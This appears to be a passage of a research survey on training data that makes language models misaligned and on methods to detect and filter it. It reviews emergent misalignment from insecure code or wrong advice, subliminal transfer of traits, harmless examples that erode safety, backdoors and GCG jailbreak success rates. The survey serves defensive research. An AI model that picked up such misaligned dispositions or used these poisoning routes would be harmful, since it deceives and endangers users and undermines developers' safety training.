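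Absorption can also start without labels on the training data. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a blog post, describes starting one adapter from a steering vector for reward hacking. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that pushes the model toward a trait. The adapter then absorbed enough of the unlabeled hacking that deleting the adapter suppressed about 63% of the behavior, while methods that use labeled examples suppressed nearly all of it. This approach avoids clustering, but someone still has to recognize the behavior well enough to write contrasting examples of it, which may be impossible if the harmful data looks harmless to any reader.

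## Harmful behavior learned from harmless-looking data

Filtering works best when the texts that teach an unwanted ability are visibly about the same subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts on that subject. Their filter has two stages:

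1. A blocklist flags every document that contains at least two of a set of technical terms. A language model picked the terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and keeps those that it scores as harmless.

The filtered models did no better than chance on sensitive biology questions when they had to score each possible answer separately, and they showed no clear drop in performance on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

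Filtering works here because the documents that contain the knowledge are largely the same as the documents on a particular topic. A text can hardly explain which mutations help a virus spread without naming the virus and the mutations. Clustering documents by their embeddings would therefore probably pick out many of the same documents as the blocklist.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found much the same with medicine, which they used as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical tokens. Their largest model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute after document filtering, and with about one seven-thousandth of the compute after token filtering. Both methods were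 more effective on larger models.

### Harmless text that filters remove

A filter can also delete text that only mentions something harmful. The blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues flagged 9.36% of documents for the last stage of training. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. A page about hospital hygiene could easily contain "pathogen" and another listed term. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little, and they warn that the lost data could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

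Deleting whole documents makes this worse. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from occasional phrases in English pages. A document filter that caught those phrases would have deleted mostly English. In their experiments, filtering individual tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents and did less damage to biology, a neighboring subject they wanted to keep.

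O'Brien and colleagues also list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering web text. For example, if a word is an insult to most speakers but an ordinary greeting in a minority community's dialect, a blocklist containing it deletes that community's conversations along with the abuse. Filtering by embedding cluster could have the same effect if the encoder groups the two kinds of text together because they share vocabulary. The risk is probably greater when filtering for abusive language than for virology, where the listed terms are technical.

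Filtering out toxic text can also make models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which this sometimes happened. The researchers in those studies suspected that a model needs some exposure to harmful behavior to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this applies to propensities, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

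### Errors that only an expert would notice

Some harmful data is about an ordinary subject but contains a fault that most readers would miss. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data.

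In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each area, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested each copy on 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment.

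Training on wrong answers in any of the eight areas made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The effect also appears in much smaller models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice, whereas over 95% of the original model's answers were aligned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on bad medical advice raised its rate of coherent but misaligned answers from 6.7% to 83.5%. These rates aren't comparable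 because Askin and colleagues counted answers that a judge model rated as unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful, and half of their test questions were medical, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only malice and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialized for coding.

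Embedding clusters would have trouble isolating these examples, because they would group them only as Python code or medical advice. A secure and an insecure answer to the same request can differ by a few characters, and in Adeola's tests an ordinary encoder responded little to such small changes. Deleting the medical cluster would still work in a dataset where all the medical answers are wrong. But Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, and found mild misalignment when only 25% were wrong. For code, the share of insecure answers had to reach 75%. In a set of 6,000 health answers with 25% wrong, deleting the cluster would remove 4,500 correct answers along with the 1,500 wrong ones.

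The request in a training example can affect what a model learns as much as the answer does. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Training on that data didn't cause emergent misalignment on their tests. An encoder applied only to the answers would have no basis for separating this dataset from the original insecure-code dataset.

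A better encoder could probably help with this kind of data. Security experts and doctors can recognize the faults, so they could label pairs of good and bad answers to train one. But an encoder trained to detect wrong doses may not detect insecure code, and it would have to group the two together before a developer could remove the disposition they share.

### Similarity and the spread of misalignment

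Similarity helps predict where emergent misalignment will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They used the original model's internal vectors to measure the cosine distance from each prompt to the centroid of the prompts in the bad dataset. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centroid tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The correlation would probably be weaker for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts.

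This measure can't detect the bad data, though, because it uses only the prompts. A dataset with the same questions and correct answers would have the same centroid. A developer could use the measure to predict where wrong answers would do damage, but not to tell whether the answers are wrong.

Misalignment also spreads beyond the topic of the training data. Askin and colleagues built datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, and the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Two datasets with the same content can therefore have quite different effects, and an encoder that captures only content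 could not tell such datasets apart.

In one experiment, however, deleting one topic cluster would remove all the harmful data and nothing else. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish.

The same experiment shows how a developer who removed only some of the harmful data could wrongly conclude from ordinary test questions that the behavior was gone. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Its answers were misaligned 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for them as a Python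 string, but almost never without that instruction.

### Sets of harmless examples that weaken safety

A dataset can make a model less safe even if no expert would object to any example in it. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers. They first used keywords to remove harmful examples and refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of their 520 harmful test requests.

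They compared random examples with two selections based on similarity to ten harmful examples about illegal activities. The first selection used cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors. The second used gradients. If g(z) is the gradient of example z, scaled to length one, the score is

g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

Here g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful examples, and g_safe is the average gradient of the same requests with safe answers. A high score means training on z pushes the model toward harmful answers more than toward safe ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model fully complied with after fine-tuning.

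| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Similar internal vectors | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Similar gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples were about as damaging. Many of the selected examples were lists, bulleted answers or math problems.

The second term in the gradient score, which lowers the score of examples that resemble safe refusals, was essential. When He and colleagues left it out, the 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores did slightly more damage than the 100 with the highest, at 53.1% against 46.6%. With the term included, the figure for the lowest-scoring examples was only 3.8%. Similarity to harmful data was therefore not enough on its own to identify the damaging examples.

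An ordinary text encoder would probably group these examples by subject, with a list of snacks near other texts about food and an equation near other mathematics. An encoder that captured meaning better wouldn't help, because the meaning is harmless. One that captured format could group the lists together, but a developer who read that cluster would still see no reason to delete it.

The union-of-groups condition also assumes that each example either shows the behavior or doesn't, which isn't clearly true here. Training once through all of Alpaca, which includes the selected examples, gave a compliance rate of 34.6%, about half the rate for the 100 examples alone. The two training runs differed in other ways, such as the number of passes through the data, but the damage seems to depend on the combination of examples in the training data, which labels on individual examples can't represent.

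### Clusters that damage safety

Clustering can nevertheless find damaging data of this kind. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters, based on the internal vectors of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each cluster represented a different question format. Fine-tuning the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of requests for lists damaged safety 15.7% more than fine-tuning it on 100 examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data. A cluster of very similar examples from Dolly was 16.3% more damaging.

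This is good evidence that a similarity measure can pick out harmful data that looks harmless, but the result depends on the measure. These clusters of the model's own vectors followed format, which was the source of the danger, unlike the clusters that Wettig and colleagues made from text embeddings.

Hsiung and colleagues knew which of the 20 clusters to try because the earlier study had found that lists were dangerous, so their result doesn't show that clustering alone would have revealed the problem. A developer without that knowledge could fine-tune a copy of the model on a sample from every cluster and test each copy with harmful requests. This would take little compute with 20 clusters of 100 examples, but the developer would be identifying the dangerous cluster from the test results rather than from the texts.

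Hsiung and colleagues think that very uniform data makes a model overfit, which erodes its safety training. They also tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the data used for later fine-tuning. They trained models on 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. The rate of harmful answers was 44.7% with the safety examples most similar to Alpaca and 39.7% with the least similar. In another comparison, with an extra defense, the gap was about 10 percentage points. But when the later data was openly harmful, the rate was slightly higher with the least similar examples (69.7%) than with the most similar (67.0%). Similarity between the two datasets seems to matter, but not always. Both this study and the one by He and colleagues relied mainly on Llama 2, a 2023 model, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

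### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on text the teacher wrote that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. A student fine-tuned on the remaining sequences chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way.

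The effect is best established for a teacher and student that start from the same base model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from the original study that helps explain why. If the two models share their starting parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

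For example, suppose a teacher and a student model each output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and start with w₁ = w₂ = 0. The teacher's parameters then change to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.2, where w₂ represents the trait. For the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 1.2 and the student outputs 0. A training step to reduce this error raises both of the student's parameters equally, so the student acquires some of the trait.

For the input (1, −1), the teacher's output is 0.8, and a training step raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. The student gets closer to the teacher overall, because w₁ starts further from the teacher's value, but it moves away from the trait. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that every trait transfers. In a student with a different starting point, the same parameter may have a different function, and copying the teacher's outputs doesn't necessarily bring the two models' parameters closer.

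In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a trait when their meaning is fixed. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher, instructed to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. Another model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained a word related to the animal. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

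They then compared it with a student trained on paraphrases written by a teacher that had no favorite animal. The table gives the percentage-point difference in how often the students named the animal as their favorite. In the last column, the original sentences insulted the animal.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
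| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The student learned to prefer dolphins even when every sentence it trained on was hostile to them. A second judge model rejected only about 2% of the unrelated paraphrases that the first had accepted. Gisler and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning may remain, but any that explain the 19-point gain would have to be very subtle. The effect was weak for three of the five animals.

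### Harmful traits in text that carries no sign of them

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can spread in a similar way to a harmless trait like a love of dolphins. They had misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary prompts, then used another model to filter out misaligned or incoherent answers. Student models trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% before training. Since the remaining answers were normal prose, the filter may have missed some slightly bad advice.

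Another of their experiments rules that out. The student read reference solutions to math problems, none of them written by the misaligned teacher, and learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The average rate of misaligned answers still rose to 21.8%. If the teacher had been the original model, its probabilities would already have matched the student's, leaving nothing to learn. The misalignment must therefore have come from the teacher's probabilities. No text encoder could detect it from the solutions, because they would be the same with any teacher.

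Text written by the teacher is a less extreme case. An encoder that captures meaning should place a paraphrase by a dolphin-loving teacher close to a neutral one, since the filter keeps only paraphrases that preserve the meaning. An encoder that captures style might do better, because the student learned the preference from some difference in the text. But one sentence about microscopes probably contains almost no evidence of the teacher's favorite animal. The most suspicious word Gisler and colleagues found was "wave", which appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones. A useful measure would probably have to compare large batches of text instead of single examples.

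A developer could avoid having to measure similarity by recording which model wrote each text. If one teacher turns out to be misaligned, the developer can delete everything it wrote. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of data in this way and testing the model that generated it. Deleting a teacher's texts would also remove any useful data in them, and someone would first have to discover that the teacher was misaligned.

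Testing a student model for one suspected trait may miss larger changes in others. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher model a preference for one of 30 colors, cities or animals, then measured how the student's preference for all 30 changed. Related preferences rose together, and data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another preference rose more than the teacher's own.

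Zhao and Zhong partly predicted this pattern by measuring how similarly different traits changed the teacher's probabilities for its first output, such as a number. Across 12 settings, the correlation between this similarity and the actual transfer ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. So a similarity measure can capture some of the hidden signal. But a developer who has only the finished text can't compute this one, because it requires the teacher's probabilities with and without the trait.

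### Discovering a trait without labels

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues introduced STIFLE, a method for finding a subliminal trait when nobody knows what it is. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while the skills that a student learns vary from task to task. The method works as follows:

1. Have the suspected teacher generate datasets for several different tasks.
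2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and record the change in its parameters, Δⱼ.
3. Calculate the average change, Δ̄, and a matrix S that records how the changes vary around that average.
4. Calculate S⁻¹Δ̄, which gives more weight to directions in which the changes are consistent.

Suppose three datasets change a model by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction. The average change is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so it points mostly toward the skill. The variances are about 10.7 and 0.02, and the changes along the two directions are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives about 0.56 for the skill and 50 for the trait. The result points almost entirely toward the trait, even though the datasets changed the model less along that direction.

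Egan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten tasks, including number sequences, code, lists of minerals and news summaries. The traits were again favorite animals. They estimated the trait direction from nine tasks and applied it to the model trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount of that direction eliminated the preference while preserving performance on the task. Pushing the model a long way along the same direction made it mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a developer could use this method to learn what the hidden trait is.

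STIFLE finds a trait in a teacher's data as a whole, but it doesn't identify which examples carry it. The developer also has to suspect a particular teacher and have several datasets known to come from it. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and someone has to interpret it. Egan and colleagues tested only one base model and used the same instruction to create the trait in every task, which makes the trait unusually consistent. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, could be much harder to find because it might affect only some of the datasets.

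## Grouping data by its effect on the model

Text embeddings compare texts by their content. A developer can instead compare texts by their effect on a model, counting two as similar if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. In principle, this measure could group insecure code with bad medical advice, or separate two answers that differ only in one dose. He et al. used it to find harmless-looking training examples that weaken a model's safety, and other researchers have since applied it to much larger datasets.

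### From a training step to a score

Let L(z) be the model's loss on example z, and let g(z) be its gradient. A small step of training on z changes the parameters by −η g(z), where η is the learning rate. The loss on another example z′ then changes by approximately

−η g(z)·g(z′)

Training on z improves the model's predictions on z′ if the dot product is positive and worsens them if it is negative. Researchers often divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine similarity and keeps a few examples with very large gradients from dominating.

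Suppose a model always gives one of two doses for a drug, and a single parameter p, currently 0.5, is the probability of the right one. The loss is −log p on an answer with the right dose and −log(1 − p) on an answer with the wrong dose, so the gradients with respect to p are −2 and 2. An ordinary encoder would give the two answers nearly the same embedding, even though their gradients are exact opposites.

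The gradient of a whole answer also includes contributions from all its other words. If the words that the two answers share contribute 10 in another direction, the gradients become (10, −2) and (10, 2), and their cosine similarity is 0.92. So with a gradient measure, too, the content that two texts share can obscure a small but important difference between them.

An influence function estimates how a behavior would change if z had counted for slightly more throughout training. The formula is

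I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here φ measures the behavior, such as the loss on a harmful answer, and ∇φ is its gradient. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters. When φ is the loss on a harmful answer, a negative result means that extra weight on z makes that answer more likely. Many researchers flip the sign so that a high score means z strongly promotes the target behavior.

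If H is the identity matrix, the formula becomes a gradient dot product, apart from the sign. H⁻¹ therefore weights the dot product in the same way that M weights a distance. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each example's dot product with the target is 1. But if the curvature is 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, the influences are −0.1 and −10, so the second example counts a hundred times as much as the first.

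*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several reasons to doubt the formula. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction, but neural networks rarely reach one. H is also far too big to invert for a large model, so researchers use approximations such as K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC. Even an exact calculation would describe the effect of removing a single example, so it can miss effects that appear only when a developer removes a group.

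### Testing what the scores find

To test influence scores, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a type of sentence, such as those with reflexive pronouns like "himself", and trained one small language model with those sentences and another without them. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then ranked about 5 million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect version.

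The results varied a lot between properties. With the largest training set, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property when it involved phrases such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did when it involved reflexive pronouns. BM25, which only matches words, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. Influence scores reached at most 35% for facts such as the capital of Poland. Plain gradient similarity did worse than the two methods that also estimated curvature.

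Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But when the test was on facts, 66% of the top ten sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things that a fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of the top sentences were fragments, such as a city and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to length one, which they think made these fragments rank highly by giving a single name more weight in a very short text.

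These were small models, and shared wording may matter less in larger ones. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) finds that shared tokens account for much of the influence in a small model, and cites earlier work in which influence depended more on abstract similarities in larger models.

Gradients rank training data differently from embeddings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 measures based on gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words, using 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible.

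They also checked how often the scores from one measure could predict which of two examples another measure would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy was consistently above 75% only for measures of the same kind. For measures of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used embeddings and the other used shared words. So switching from embeddings to gradients is a much bigger change than switching from one encoder to another.

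When Schoenegger and Roth read some of the nearest neighbors, they found safety refusals next to statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date. These have no topic in common, but in both the assistant describes its own limits. This is close to grouping by disposition, but it isn't good evidence for gradients because a text encoder often put the same examples together.

### Tracing misaligned answers to insecure code

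Emergent misalignment is a hard test for any similarity measure because the training data is code and the harmful answers are about something else. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether gradients connect the answers to the code. They collected clearly misaligned answers from a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar each example's gradient was, on average, to the gradients of the misaligned answers.

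The AUC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. Mistral's result is impressive because the two sets of code look very similar on the surface. If the scores in each set follow bell curves of equal width, deleting the higher-scoring half of the data would remove 78% of the insecure examples for Mistral, and 78% of the deleted examples would be insecure. Both figures would be only 57% for Qwen. If one example in ten were insecure, the same cutoffs would lower the insecure share of the deleted examples to about 28% for Mistral and 13% for Qwen.

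To filter data before training on it, a developer needs gradients from a model that isn't yet misaligned. In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues repeat the test with the original models, and also with misaligned answers from the other model.

| Source of the gradients | Source of the misaligned answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
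| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

Before fine-tuning, every result was close to chance, and the original Mistral model scored secure code slightly higher than insecure code. The useful grouping appeared only after fine-tuning had made the models misaligned. A developer could still fine-tune a trial copy and trace its misaligned answers back to the data, but someone would have to notice those answers first. The fine-tuned models had also trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, so familiarity with the insecure examples may explain part of the separation.

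The 0.247, from gradients of the fine-tuned Qwen model and answers from Mistral, is worse than chance. Secure code scored higher than insecure code about three times out of four, so a developer who deleted the highest-scoring examples would delete mostly good code and could not detect the mistake from the scores alone.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues had more success with a broader target. They started from Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and used the gradients of a small, ordinary Qwen model to compare each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers and called the rest SafeTulu. For comparison, they separately removed a random 20%, the 20% chosen by a language model that judged how safe each text was, and the 20% chosen by He and colleagues' gradient score.

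They then attacked the trained models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
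| Content judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Score of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 22%, the relative drop for Qwen, which equals 10.7 percentage points. The gains were only 3 to 7 points against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns. Performance on most tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics stayed about the same.

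This grouping was available in advance and transferred from one small model to three model families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that general damage to safety leaves a more direct trace than insecure code does, because insecure code is only indirectly linked to misaligned answers. That seems plausible, but they tested only one set of unsafe answers and no specific disposition such as flattery.

When data was removed by gradient score, Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share removed rose to 20%, but removing 40% brought it back to 39.0%, about where it started. With the content judge, the lowest rate was 35.0%, after removing 10%. The gradient score therefore identified more damaging data than the judge did, but removing data further down its ranking raised the attack success rate again.

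The filter deleted 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41% from WildGuardMix, which looks odd because both are sources of safety training data. One deleted example is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. The content judge removed similar percentages of both datasets, which suggests that the two methods responded partly to the subject of a request and not just to the answer.

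The four answers from the invented encoder show how this can happen. Suppose their gradients are (3, 1) for careless medicine, (3, −1) for careful medicine, (−3, 1) for careless cooking and (−3, −1) for careful cooking. A developer who uses the careless medical answer as the target gets these dot products:

| Target | Careless medicine | Careful medicine | Careless cooking | Careful cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
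| Careless medicine, (3, 1) | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| Careless minus careful medicine, (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

With the single target, the careful medical answer ranks far above the careless cooking answer. Subtracting the gradient of a careful answer to the same question removes the topic, and the score then identifies careless answers in both subjects. He and colleagues subtract safe answers for this reason. In the SafeTulu comparison, though, the score with subtraction did worse than the one without. Real safe and unsafe answers differ in length, tone and much else, so subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate harmfulness. The two methods also differed in other ways, such as whether they compared an example with one average of unsafe answers or with several clusters of them.

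In mathematics and code, the gradient filter made distinctions that the judge didn't. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of the examples from each of three mathematics sources, while the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%. In one of these sources, the gradient filter tended to remove examples in which the model's code had crashed with an error message. Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that such examples damage safety. They could test this by removing only those examples and retraining.

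### Scoring examples with a concept vector

A target made of specific answers captures their wording and subject as well as the behavior. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a misaligned model's answer that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity verification and privacy. When they used influence functions to find the training data behind that answer, the main themes in the data included legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

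Concept Influence instead uses a concept vector v, a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for a trait such as "evil". A developer can make one by averaging the activations on answers that show the trait and subtracting the average on answers that don't. Let a(x, y) be the activations on prompt x with answer y. The method replaces the target's loss in the influence function with v·a, the strength of the trait in the target. For the same revenge answer, the main themes then included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

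Two cheaper scores avoid gradients altogether:

- Projection difference: v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y is the training answer and y′ is the answer that the model itself would give.
- Vector filter: v·a(x, y).

Kowal and colleagues derive both as rough approximations of Concept Influence. They ignore the curvature and how parameters affect activations, which leaves the dot product of v with the loss gradient at one layer. They then replace that gradient with the difference between the training answer's activations and those of the model's own answer. Dropping the activations of the model's own answer gives the vector filter.

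Suppose a malicious answer to a cooking question scores 0.9 along v, and the model's own answer scores 0.1. A harmless summary of a murder trial might also score 0.9 because of its subject, and so would the model's own summary. The vector filter gives both training examples 0.9. The projection difference is 0.8 for the malicious answer and 0 for the summary, which reflects that training on the summary would teach the model little.

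Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each with equal numbers of normal and harmful examples. The harmful examples were extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. For each score, they removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model and had a language model judge how evil the retrained model's answers were.

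With Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. On the mathematics errors, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum has no evil content, so its activations probably don't point toward "evil" even if training on it moves the model in that direction. Projection difference did better than the vector filter on these errors but was less reliable than the scores that use gradients.

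Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, which also needed time to estimate the Hessian. Concept Influence uses gradients and seems impractical for a large dataset at this speed, but some gradient methods are much faster. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight GPUs, or roughly 0.03 GPU-seconds per example. They used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, ignored curvature and computed gradients for just its last four blocks.

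On real conversations, the vector filter took the least compute and also worked best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public set of conversations with an assistant raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score with an evil score of 0.8. The evil scores were all low, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with deliberately harmful data.

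The scores that use a concept vector mostly correlated more strongly with one another than the two gradient-free scores did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence uses both a vector and gradients, and its correlation with ordinary influence functions was only moderate, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure different kinds of influence. One is based on how an example's activations line up with a trait, and the other is based on how training on the example would change the model's predictions, so a text about evil won't necessarily be one that makes a model more evil.

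### Harmful examples with unequal effects

Some harmful examples do much more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then removed different fifths of the data and retrained. It compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
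| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Every set removed here has a purity of 100%, because every example is bad advice, but the effects of removing these sets differ by almost 15 percentage points. The gap was wider when training used only 5% of the examples, with misalignment rates from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples were chosen.

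Purity and recall count every harmful example equally, so they can rank two methods in the wrong order. When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence was at least as effective at changing the misalignment rate. WildGuard would be the better choice here for producing a clean dataset, but influence scores might work better for a developer who can remove only some of the bad advice.

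The researchers couldn't determine what makes an example influential. Advice that was clearly wrong or overconfident tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by those traits changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

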